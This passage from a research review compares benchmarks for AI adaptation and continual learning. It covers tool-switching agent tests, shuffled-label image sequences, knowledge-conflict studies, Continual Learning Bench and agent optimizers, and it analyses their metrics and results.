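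The main measure is *set-shifting accuracy*:

$$\Phi=\prod_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the agent's calls to the three groups in the *k*-th stretch of turns that go to the working group. The count starts after the switch from A to B at turn 15 and includes control stretches. If an agent sends 80% of its calls to the working group in one stretch and 50% in the next, its score over those two stretches is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

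Ye also reports how many turns the agent completes. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working lookup tool, uses the required supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the email. Calls to broken tools don't affect whether a turn is complete. The table gives results for the three branches after turn 40, with the share of calls and the completed turns measured over turns 41 to 65.

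| Model | Measure | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Set-shifting accuracy | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| | Calls to the working group | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| | Turns completed | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Set-shifting accuracy | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| | Calls to the working group | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| | Turns completed | 94% | 75% | 66% |
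| MiMo V2.5 | Set-shifting accuracy | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| | Calls to the working group | 40% | 82% | 17% |
| | Turns completed | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Set-shifting accuracy | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| | Calls to the working group | 70% | 74% | 23% |
| | Turns completed | 80% | 74% | 39% |

With the new group, DeepSeek has by far the highest set-shifting accuracy, but GPT-5.5 completes the most turns. The two measures rank the models differently because GPT-5.5 usually calls other groups along with the working one. An agent that makes one working call and one broken call on every turn has a share of one half in every stretch, so its set-shifting accuracy is 0.25 after two stretches and 0.125 after three, even if it completes every turn.

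The controls confirm that GPT-5.5's low score has little to do with the switch back to A. It sent 52% of its calls to the working group whether or not the group had changed. In contrast, the switch reduced DeepSeek's share from 86% to 53% and its turn completion rate by 19 percentage points.

All four models had more trouble when the correct group was one that had never worked before. GPT-5.5's completion rate was 11 percentage points lower than in the control, and it completed only 69% of turns when C first worked after turn 65, following a return to A. GPT-5.5 tended to call several groups, but this helped only partly because on many turns it didn't try C at all.

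Ye then checked whether the agents were returning to the group that had just stopped working. Returning counts as perseveration only if the agent had settled on that group, which Ye defines as sending it at least 80% of calls in the five turns before the switch. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When they then failed to call C, DeepSeek went back to B in 100% of cases and Gemini in 93%. GPT-5.5 and MiMo had each settled on B in only two runs. MiMo mainly had trouble finding a routine that worked, rather than giving one up.

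In a smaller test of six runs, Claude Opus 4.8's results for the new group were similar to GPT-5.5's. Claude completed 99% of turns, although it sent only 34% of its calls to C. When A later worked again, Claude sent 97% of its calls there.

### Inflexible, hedging or unsure of the goal?

Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that last succeeded, switch groups as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The table shows average set-shifting accuracy over the whole tree.

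| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Even an ideal agent wastes a call or two after each switch, so 0.86 is close to the maximum. GPT-5.5 could clearly tell which group worked and follow it. But the instruction describes almost exactly what the measure rewards, including avoiding mixed calls. The two scores show that GPT-5.5 can carry out this strategy when told to but doesn't choose it by itself.

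The agent had little reason to avoid extra calls. In this test, an extra call carries no penalty and can rescue a turn if another tool fails, so hedging is sensible. The harness's standard instructions to be "targeted and efficient" count somewhat against extra calls, but the agent had no guidance on how to weigh efficiency against reliability. In real use, extra calls could also cause delays or exceed a service's limits.

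In another experiment, the tool descriptions strongly affected this choice. Ye used a cloud-storage version with five groups, described either as parts of one service or as competing providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn in the first case and an average of 1.15 in the second. The first set of descriptions also told the agent that it needed every group to see the whole picture, so its set-shifting accuracy was zero in that case because it followed them.

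The agents may also have had too little reason to look for a working tool. In one run, DeepSeek kept calling group A after the switch to C, noted that all its lookups had failed, and took a free time from a supporting tool instead. It drafted an email for 1:30 p.m. in Room 2A. In a run with the added instruction, DeepSeek found group C on the same turn and chose the same time and room. Ye's scoring counts only the second run as a success, but both runs would have given the user much the same proposal.

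Clearer failure messages made little difference. When the broken tools reported that they were temporarily unavailable, GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy on one path went from 0.06 to 0.05, and DeepSeek's average also barely changed. Ye concludes that sparse feedback alone doesn't explain the rigid behaviour. But these checks used only four or five runs with the new message, and the word "temporarily" gives a model a reason to try the same tool again later.

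Hedging in response to an unclear goal explains most of GPT-5.5's low score, and the turns on which it never tried group C are the best evidence of inflexibility. DeepSeek often perseverated, but the instruction largely stopped this. The same instruction hardly helped MiMo or Gemini, so an unclear goal is a less convincing explanation for them.

Familiarity with the card-sorting test probably matters less here, because the tools and requests don't resemble it. Ye searched the models' written reasoning for references to a benchmark, test or experiment and found none in 35,095 passages from DeepSeek and 37 in 44,240 from MiMo. The published counts don't cover GPT-5.5, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

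GPT-5 did very well at card sorting, while GPT-5.5 did worse with tools. The card-sorting test may have been easier to recognise, but its prompt also warned of rule changes and allowed only one answer per card, which makes hedging impossible. Those conditions could explain some of the difference. An agent test with the same warning and a limit of one lookup per turn would show how much of it remains.

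## Do continual-learning benchmarks require adaptation?

In continual learning, one network trains on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier ones. It learns each task by updating its weights on labelled training data, so those data are the task evidence. Researchers want the network to have both *retention* and *plasticity*. Retention is how well it still performs earlier tasks, and a decline in retention is called forgetting. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) defines plasticity as the network's capacity to keep learning new mappings from its current state. A network with frozen weights has perfect retention but no plasticity.

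Many of the standard sequences contain no contradictions, so a single fixed network could in principle solve all their tasks.

### Permuted MNIST

The best-known sequence of tasks uses MNIST's handwritten digits. For each task, the designer chooses a random rearrangement of the pixels and applies it the same way in every picture, leaving the labels unchanged. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, trace this design to a 2013 study of what features networks learn.

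A 3 with its pixels rearranged one way and a 3 with them rearranged another way are different inputs with the same label. MNIST pictures have blank borders, so the positions of the blank pixels reveal which rearrangement is in use, a task leak like the one in Kirsch and colleagues' transformed digits. The static ceiling is therefore close to 100%. The tasks don't conflict, so if a network forgets an old rearrangement, the cause is the order of training or a lack of capacity.

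A single fixed model can also solve sequences that introduce new classes. In Split MNIST, a model first learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on, but an ordinary ten-digit classifier solves all five tasks.

Changing the labels as well as the pixels doesn't necessarily create a contradiction. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) reshuffles both for each new task, so a 3 might get the label 5. Similar shuffling stopped MAML from memorising its tasks, but here the scrambled pixels still reveal the task, so a static solution still exists. The researchers wanted to limit how much one task helps with the next, which doesn't require contradictions.

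Farquhar and Gal criticise Permuted MNIST for a different reason. New situations usually look confusingly like old ones, whereas a freshly scrambled digit looks unlike any earlier training image. They compare the scrambling to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover. Early in training on a new task, a network's predictions were less certain when the pixels were scrambled (average entropy 0.453) than when the task consisted of unfamiliar digits (0.003). Both values are far below the 2.3 of an even guess among ten digits.

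Several methods protect old knowledge by penalising changes to important weights, but confident errors cause large changes that can overwhelm the penalty. Permuted MNIST produces smaller changes, so it makes these methods look better than they are. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, is known for doing well on Permuted MNIST, but when Farquhar and Gal tested it on Split MNIST with one set of outputs for all the tasks, it forgot every task except the latest.

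### Sequences that change the labels

A designer can make tasks contradict each other by changing only the labels and keeping the pictures unchanged. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi et al., 2026) does this with Shuffle CIFAR-10, which has 100 tasks of 5,000 photographs each. Every task draws a new permutation of the ten class labels, so cats might have label 4 in one task and label 9 in the next. The static ceiling, which is the best average accuracy a fixed classifier can reach, is 10% across all equally likely permutations. For a particular set of 100 permutations it is about 15%, because each class gets some labels more often than others by chance.

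In a random-label sequence, each picture gets its own random label regardless of what it shows, so a network can only memorise the pairs. The name covers two designs. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, and Lillo and Cheney both use the one that keeps the same pictures and relabels them for every task, so their tasks contradict each other.

Razavi Rohani and colleagues instead draw 1,200 random pictures for each task. If these come from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, two tasks share only about 29 pictures on average, so one fixed set of labels could be about 99% accurate across both. Even over all 100 tasks, a table listing each picture's most frequent label would get about 48% right. This sequence mostly tests how quickly a network can memorise labels for new pictures, because the network rarely has to replace an old label.

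| Sequence | What changes between tasks | Static ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | pixel order | near 100% |
| Kumar and colleagues' version | pixel order and class labels | near 100% |
| Random-label CIFAR-10, Razavi Rohani and colleagues | the pictures and their labels | 99% for two tasks, 48% for 100 |
| Shuffle CIFAR-10 | class labels | 15% for 100 tasks |
| Random labels, Liu and Mou | each picture's label | near chance over many tasks |

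### Why average accuracy punishes adaptation

The usual score in continual learning is the final network's average accuracy over all the tasks so far. This makes sense when the tasks are compatible. But suppose a network trains on ten tasks with shuffled labels and adapts perfectly each time. It gets 100% on the current task and an average of 10% on the nine earlier ones, for a score of 19%. A network that learned the first task perfectly and then stopped learning also scores 19%.

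The forgetting metric, usually the drop in accuracy on a task since the network learned it, is even more misleading. The network that adapts perfectly loses 90 points on the earlier tasks, while the network that stopped learning loses none.

A network could handle contradictory tasks by storing every mapping, if a cue at test time identified the task. But Farquhar and Gal recommend testing without task labels and with the same outputs for all tasks, because labels and separate outputs make weak methods look strong. Their advice suits tasks that form one consistent problem, such as recognising ten digits. When tasks contradict each other, no network tested this way can be correct on both old and new tasks.

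Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, proves how close a network can come. A small network trains alternately on two sets of yes-or-no labels for the same 128 inputs. Its score on each set is *e* raised to minus the loss, so 1 is perfect. Where the two sets disagree, any probability the network gives to one answer is unavailable for the other, and the product of the two probabilities is at most ¼. If the sets disagree on a share *r* of the inputs, the product of the two scores is therefore at most 4<sup>−*r*</sup>. The best balanced result is 2<sup>−*r*</sup> on each, and the distance *d* from a perfect score on both satisfies

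$$d\ \ge\ \sqrt{2}\,\big(1-2^{-r}\big)$$

The distance is at least 0.41 with disagreement on half the inputs, and at least about 0.71 with disagreement on nearly all of them. Across 9,720 training runs, the level of disagreement explained 94% of the variation in the logarithm of this distance. Changing the number of weights by a factor of 16 made essentially no difference, as one would expect if the limit comes from the labels.

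Skriloff treats a short distance as a sign of plasticity, but the measure favors networks that compromise between the tasks. When the label sets are opposites, a network that has learned to predict the current one with high confidence scores nearly 1 on it and nearly 0 on the other, so its distance is about 1. A network that assigns each answer a probability of 50% on every input has learned neither task, yet its distance is 0.71. In the experiments, the shortest distances came from switching tasks before the network could finish learning the current one.

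### Measures that remain meaningful

Kumar and colleagues argue that a network should be judged on data as it arrives. For example, a system that detects credit-card fraud doesn't need to remember a trick that new security measures have made impossible. They therefore use *average online accuracy*, the share of correct predictions over the whole stream.

One experiment used a version of Permuted MNIST in which the first task returned on every second turn. One network could replay up to a million stored examples and another only a thousand. The second network soon forgot tasks that never returned, yet the two had similar online accuracy. A third network had its weights and stored examples erased after every task. This hurt performance when tasks lasted 2,000 training steps but had little effect when they lasted 20,000, because relearning then took up only a small part of each task. With ten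 units per hidden layer, erasing everything worked better than keeping it.

Those tasks were compatible, so remembering them all was possible, but it helped little. With contradictory tasks, remembering could do harm, because half of each training batch in these experiments came from the stored examples, and most of those would have the wrong labels after a label shuffle.

If an old mapping returns, it is also useful to measure how quickly the network relearns it. Razavi Rohani and colleagues copy the final network, train the copy briefly on an earlier task and average its accuracy during that training. They repeat the measurement on networks with random starting weights and on networks training on each task for the first time.

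| Shuffle CIFAR-10 | Accuracy at end of task | Early accuracy, random starting weights | Early accuracy, new mapping | Early accuracy, old mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMoSync | 92.8% | 32.0% | 40.2% | 45.9% |
| Continual Backprop | 90.1% | 37.2% | 37.7% | 38.7% |
| CReLU | 89.4% | 31.1% | 39.9% | 43.3% |
| ReDo | 77.4% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 42.7% |
| L2Init + EWC | 69.7% | 32.1% | 35.5% | 36.8% |

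NeuMoSync adds a small controller that adjusts every neuron in the main network and can blend in a slowly changing copy of that network's weights. Continual Backprop resets neurons that have become useless, and ReDo resets inactive ones. CReLU changes the activation function so that neurons are less likely to become inactive. L2Init + EWC penalises moving away from the starting weights or from weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

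NeuMoSync was about 14 points more accurate when relearning an old mapping than when starting from random weights. But it also gained about 8 points on new mappings, so that much of the improvement reflects useful features or faster learning in general. Memory of the old mapping can explain at most the remaining 6 or so points. Some of those may come from the final network's longer training, since the scores for new mappings are averaged over the whole sequence. Testing the final network on a mapping it was never trained on would show how much of the gain comes from longer training.

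### How well networks cope with new labels

On Shuffle CIFAR-10, NeuMoSync led Continual Backprop by only 2.7 points at the end of each task. MAML came even closer, with 92.4%, although it had trained on similar tasks beforehand and returned to its learned starting weights at every switch. On random-label CIFAR-10, NeuMoSync averaged 64.7%, compared with 38.2% for Continual Backprop and 21.6% for MAML. The random-label sequence has few contradictions, so NeuMoSync's larger lead there is better evidence of fast memorisation than of replacing an old mapping.

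The choice of baseline also matters. A small vision transformer averaged 60.4% on the random-label sequence, much closer to NeuMoSync's average than the methods designed to preserve plasticity were. Over the last tenth of the tasks, however, the transformer's average fell to 47.2%, while NeuMoSync's rose to 69.3%. These late-task averages show the transformer's loss of plasticity more clearly than the overall averages do.

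The penalty that L2Init + EWC places on changing old weights may not be the main reason for its low score. Razavi Rohani and colleagues chose each method's settings by final accuracy, and for Shuffle CIFAR-10 this selected the strongest EWC penalty they tried. If the penalty were the main problem, the weakest one should have given the highest accuracy.

The early-accuracy figures in the table are for training pictures, which a network sees up to 20 times per task. A network can label these correctly by learning the new name of each class or by memorising individual pictures. Testing it on pictures of the same classes that it has not seen would distinguish between the two.

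Lillo and Cheney studied a single task switch. They first trained networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. During this training, GROW networks started small and activated more units, PRUNE networks started large and lost units, and DENSE networks kept a fixed structure. Lillo and Cheney then permuted the labels, left the pictures unchanged and trained for another 2,400 steps. A static solution would get only about 1% accuracy under a new random permutation, so nearly all later accuracy has to come from adaptation.

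| Where units were added or removed | Measured after | GROW | DENSE | PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifying layers only | 500 steps | about 25% | 19% | 16% |
| Final classifying layers only | 2,400 steps | about 51% | about 51% | about 51% |
| All stages of feature extraction | 2,400 steps | 41.9% | 51.3% | 46.2% |

Growth made adaptation faster but did not improve the end result when changes were limited to the final layers. The grown networks ranked last when changes extended throughout the feature extractor.

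In principle, this switch requires very little learning. The classes are the same, so rearranging the connections to the 100 outputs would restore the original accuracy at once. The grown and pruned networks with changes only in the final layers scored about 61% before the switch, and were still about ten points below that after 2,400 further steps. Training by small corrections evidently doesn't produce this rearrangement.

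A network's current accuracy can also be a poor predictor of how well it will adapt. One activation function that Lillo and Cheney tried lowered accuracy on the original labels but made the grown networks substantially better at learning permuted labels.

### Does plasticity loss depend on abrupt switches?

Liu and Mou question the sudden switches that these sequences share. Word meanings, for example, usually change gradually. "Sick" has come to mean "cool" while still meaning "ill", and people understand both.

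The first experiment reproduced the usual result. A four-layer network learned random labels for MNIST digits, and the labels changed abruptly between tasks. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. A second experiment changed the labels gradually. When an image's label changed from 7 to 2, for example, the training target moved from 100% probability for 7 towards equal probability for every label, then towards 100% for 2. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when each change took 50 small steps. With two steps, it still declined, but less than with an abrupt change.

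The researchers argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them. After an abrupt change, the network may start far from any good solution and get stuck. They prove a version of this under idealised conditions and conclude that existing benchmarks may exaggerate how much plasticity networks lose in realistic settings.

Caution is warranted because the intermediate targets themselves help the network change its answer, by training it to abandon the old one before the new one arrives. Only someone who already knows both labels can build these targets. Using more steps may also mean more training, unless the total is held constant.

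Abrupt switches also do not always cause a collapse. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger network with a standard penalty on large weights kept nearly perfect training accuracy through abrupt relabelling. The same penalty did not prevent collapse in the small MNIST network. Plasticity loss therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the switch.

Liu and Mou also found that scrambling pixels abruptly, without changing labels, lowered an unprotected network's accuracy by only about 10 points over 100 tasks. This fits the idea that contradictions make a sequence harder, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Random labels also remove any pattern that could carry over to new pictures, and the pixel test measured accuracy on unseen pictures, while the random-label test used training pictures. Shuffled class labels would make a fairer comparison because they contradict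 each other but still have a pattern to learn.

Gradual change also removes the sudden conflict that a mapping switch is meant to create. A slowly changing sequence tests whether a network can track the change, but not how it responds when an answer that was right a moment ago becomes wrong.

### Where one task ends and the next begins

If the mapping changes gradually, someone has to decide where to divide the stream into tasks. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) show that this decision affects the results. They trained a network to imitate a second network whose weights drifted along a fixed path. Dividing the same path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks, with the same total computation, changed which parts the network retained. Presenting the tasks in reverse order reversed the pattern of errors along the path.

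How the stream is divided into tasks can change the score even when it doesn't affect training, because forgetting is defined as a loss of accuracy on earlier tasks. Suppose a network trains on one mapping, then for equally long on its exact opposite, and adapts perfectly to both. If each mapping counts as one task, accuracy on the first task drops by 100 points, so forgetting is 100 points. If each half is split in two, there are four tasks. Accuracy on the first two drops by 100 points and accuracy on the third doesn't change, so average forgetting is 67 points. The network and its answers are the same in both cases, and so is online accuracy over the whole stream, which doesn't depend on the division.

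A label-changing sequence has natural boundaries where the correct answers change, but standard benchmarks often have none. Korte and colleagues note that researchers divide CIFAR-100 into tasks of 2 to 50 classes, and often change the order of the tasks and the classes in each one between runs. As with Meta-World, the benchmark's name isn't enough to identify which test a paper used.

Some methods also use the task boundaries during training. When a task ends, EWC calculates which weights to protect. In the NeuMoSync comparison, MAML returned to its starting weights when a new task began. A boundary signals that the old answers may be wrong, which a network without that signal has to infer from its errors.

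## How far do results on artificial contradictions carry over to real use?

Researchers created most of the contradictions described so far by shuffling labels, reversing a goal or replacing one rule with another. Yin and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible. They imagine a system that suggests prescriptions to doctors, with each patient as a separate task. The input is the patient's symptoms, and the task evidence is a record of how that patient responded to earlier prescriptions. Symptoms and prescriptions are closely related, so a designer can't pair them at random, as one can with handwritten characters and their labels. But without shuffling, the model may memorise the training patients, and it would then do no better on a new patient than an ordinary model trained on everyone's records.

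One objection to artificial contradictions is that they are unrealistic. In many fields, relabelling can't produce a sensible set of contradictory tasks. Where it can, random labels remove the structure that makes real tasks learnable from a few examples. For example, a doctor who sees a patient react badly to one penicillin will be wary of the others too. In a test with shuffled labels, learning one class's label only rules out that label for the other classes.

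Real contradictions also tend to affect only a few answers. The prescription problem contains contradictions because two people with the same infection may need different antibiotics if one is allergic. But if 95% of patients can take the standard drug, a system that ignores their histories is right 95% of the time, compared with 20% for a static solution to a task with five shuffled labels. A model could therefore do well on shuffled labels, where every answer depends on the evidence, and still miss an allergy in a patient's record.

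### What artificial tasks offer in return

Artificial tasks are less realistic but give the designer more control. When the designer generates the mapping, the correct answer is certain, and a mapping drawn at random just before the test can't be in any model's training data. Failures are also easier to explain. In LatentGym's guessing game, for instance, the experimenter knows which pattern an agent should have noticed and when it had enough evidence to notice it.

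Realistic benchmarks don't always have a reliable answer key. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, are broken. A model that fails a broken task may still have understood it.

Artificial tests can also expose weaknesses that established ones miss. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with high scores on established tests of reasoning and language had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. The researchers think the most likely reason is that some established benchmarks don't require the abilities they are meant to measure. But they don't recommend their invented languages as new benchmarks. It is also unclear whether a weakness found this way matters in practice.

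### Contradictions that occur naturally

Some contradictions arise in real use without anyone designing them. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of football's men's world champions, who were Argentina from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. The correct answer to the same question changed after that match. Conventions also differ between codebases, so the same new function may need tabs in one project and spaces in another. One user may want a comment on every line of code, while another wants none.

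Such changes affect only some answers. Spain's victory changes the answer to "Who are the world champions?" but not to "Who won in 2022?" A model has to work out which answers change, and a test that reverses every answer doesn't measure that ability.

Fouilhé and colleagues studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have memorized. They gave 31 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, a false statement, for example that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. They used 47,299 prompts on capitals and about 1,900 on five other kinds of fact. The models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time on average, from 7% for company founders to 58% for official languages.

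Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models are better at following flipped labels. Part of the explanation is that small models often hadn't learned the answer. The GPT-2 models, for example, couldn't name the author of a single book in the test even without a conflict. The evidence in the prompt was also weaker. Flipped-label tests usually give many consistent examples, while this test gave one unsupported claim, which a well-informed reader has good reason to doubt.

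Rewording the question as a sentence beginning "Of course" shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers by 95 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives 80 as the maximum for any model. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false statement made all 31 models more likely to accept it. Further training after pretraining lowered the rate of remembered answers by 13 points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral models.

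These figures measure which source a model follows, and neither choice is always correct. Fouilhé and colleagues note that a model should usually accept new facts in its prompt but resist false information planted by an attacker. The designer of a shuffled-label test can declare the examples correct, but natural contradictions also require the model to judge whether the evidence is trustworthy.

### New domains and changed facts

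*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of change that researchers often treat as one: change in "space", where a model meets a new domain, and change in "time", where the task stays the same but the world changes. The new domains in the study merely differ from one another, whereas a changed fact contradicts the old one. In both cases, a model goes through several stages and updates its weights, prompt or memory at each one, within a fixed computing budget. After each stage, it takes the tests for all the stages, past and future.

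The researchers applied eight updating methods to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. To test changed facts, they compared four copies of Wikipedia made between November 2025 and February 2026, after the model's pretraining data ended. The model had to learn 500 changed facts at a time. A second set of questions, about facts that had not changed, served as a control, like a run without a switch. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

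Different methods did best when the domain changed and when facts changed. SDFT trains a model on new material while keeping its predictions close to those of its previous version. After stages on tool use, finance and biology, it was the only method at or above its starting level in all three. But it did poorly on the changed facts, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, lost nearly all of its large gain in finance when training moved on to biology. It had the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, though its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

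GRPO, which trains a model with rewards for correct answers, learned some changed facts without losing as much accuracy on the others. It did badly on another test where the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. A single report is a weak predictor of the share price, so the rewards were mostly noise. SDFT did better, and its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, although few future years were left to test by then.

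A researcher who had tested only new domains would therefore have chosen SDFT and been disappointed when facts changed. But even the best score on changed facts was low, and all the results come from one small model that did not write out its reasoning.

In another test, the agent's own actions changed the correct answer. For example, the agent might have to create a label in an email program, rename it, and then apply the renamed label to a message. A store of written advice from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, success was close to zero with or without the advice.

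### Continual Learning Bench

The most thorough attempt at a realistic test is Continual Learning Bench, which Snorkel AI and researchers at two American universities published in June 2026. It has 301 problems in six domains, and a system works through each domain's problems in sequence.

| Domain | Problems | What a system can learn | Does the correct answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | which 13 channels exist, including silent ones | no |
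| Software | 19 bug fixes in two Python projects | where the relevant code and tests are | no, though the project changes once |
| Epidemiology | 20 datasets on a fictional disease | how patients' traits affect survival | no |
| Databases | 40 questions about product reviews | what the obscure table and column names mean | yes, after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | the weaknesses of each opponent | yes, at four changes of opponent |
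| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | growth rates and price effects | no |

A domain has to meet three criteria. Systems must start well below the maximum score, the problems must share a hidden structure that general training doesn't teach, and early problems must provide information that helps with later ones. Two of the researchers checked each domain. Then two or three outside experts judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge carried over from one problem to the next, and whether performance would measurably improve. Each expert spent about two hours per review round.

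The main measure compares a system that remembers earlier problems with the same system starting afresh each time:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}}-\bar r_{\text{no memory}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{no memory}}}$$

Here the *r̄* terms are average rewards and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible average reward. The formula has the same form as the normalised score for contradictory tasks, except that it uses the system's own score without memory instead of the static ceiling. A separate reward score compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory, which scores zero by definition.

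The systems differ mainly in what they keep. "Full history" keeps the whole conversation, and "notepad" has the model write notes for itself. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, while ACE maintains a written playbook. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress their history when it gets long. The table lists the scores on Snorkel AI's leaderboard in late November 2026, with the gains from the June paper for comparison.

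| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Gain in June | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | 20.2% | $18 |
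| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | 7.8% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.5% | 16.4% | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | 14.6% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% | $13 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6% | 3.6% | 6.2% | $15 |

All twelve systems gained from experience, but none captured more than about a quarter of the possible improvement. The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The reward results support this for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got a higher reward with a notepad. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained slightly more than full history but got a lower reward, because it does worse when it starts without memories.

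Small differences in this table mean little. In the June paper, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 with full history was about 9 points. The researchers also ran the version without memory only once per domain, and the published margins don't include random variation from that run. No model on the leaderboard is newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, so the scores don't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. Snorkel AI is still preparing a human baseline for some of the domains.

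#### Do its tasks contradict each other?

Results on artificial contradictions mostly don't carry over to real use. In four of the six domains, what a system has to learn stays the same throughout. For example, new radio channels become active as the scans go on, but the scoring uses the same full list of 13 channels for every scan. A fixed solution therefore exists, and a model that already had the list could score almost perfectly on the first scan.

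The database also contains differences that only look like contradictions. It stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, but each question names the product group, so one fixed rule covers both cases.

After question 20, a simulated migration creates real contradictions. The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, while the old column remains. A query that used to find the right price still runs, but now returns an outdated one. The published totals combine the questions before and after the migration, so readers can't tell how much each system lost because of it.

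Poker provides the clearest contradictions. Bluffing is pointless against an opponent who calls every bet but profitable against one who folds too often, so the right action with the same cards can depend on the opponent. Five of the twelve systems won less with memory than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the unit of betting) over the 120 hands, compared with 317 when it started each hand afresh. The notes may have been outdated because they described a previous opponent, or they may simply have been bad. Repeating the comparison against one unchanging opponent would help separate these explanations.

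A system can also revise its beliefs when nothing has changed. In one sales run with constant underlying growth rates, an agent lowered its estimate of demand for a bed and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it raised the estimate and predicted a rise from 321 to 580.

The benchmark tests whether a system can build up knowledge over a long sequence, which shuffled-label tests barely measure. It is a much weaker test of whether a system can drop an answer that used to be right, because a system that never discarded anything could still do well in four of the six domains.

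### Agents that carry experience from task to task

Two other studies of agents found that early gains can be a poor guide to later results. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used three methods to improve an agent built on GPT-5.5 by editing its prompt, tools or surrounding code, without changing its weights. Each method could learn from 200 attempts at 12 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added ten new tasks, and finally allowed another 200 attempts on all 22.

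| Agent | 12 original tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 tasks after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 77.3% |

The figures for the ten new tasks are calculated from the published pass rates on the 12 original tasks and on all 22. GEPA improved the agent on the original tasks but made it worse on the new ones. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, and much of it was advice about particular tasks. Meta Harness gained least on the original tasks but did best on the new ones. However, it passed only one more attempt than RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, out of 20 attempts (two per task).

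RELAI-VCL rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already do. The researchers, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, credit this rule for its results. The rule suits Terminal-Bench because the tasks are compatible, so a correct old solution stays correct. If an old answer became wrong, the rule could block the change the agent needed.

The researchers say their test is unrealistic in several ways. The tasks have little to do with one another, whereas failures at a real company often involve the same tools and policies. In the test, an agent can repeat a task as often as the budget allows, and a reliable program checks the result. In real use, a developer may see a single failed attempt and have no way to reproduce it or confirm that a fix works. The study also had only two rounds.

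*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents get better at machine-learning research as they go from one problem to the next. Five agents had 30 minutes per problem to build a predictive model. In one condition, an agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and in the other it started each problem without them.

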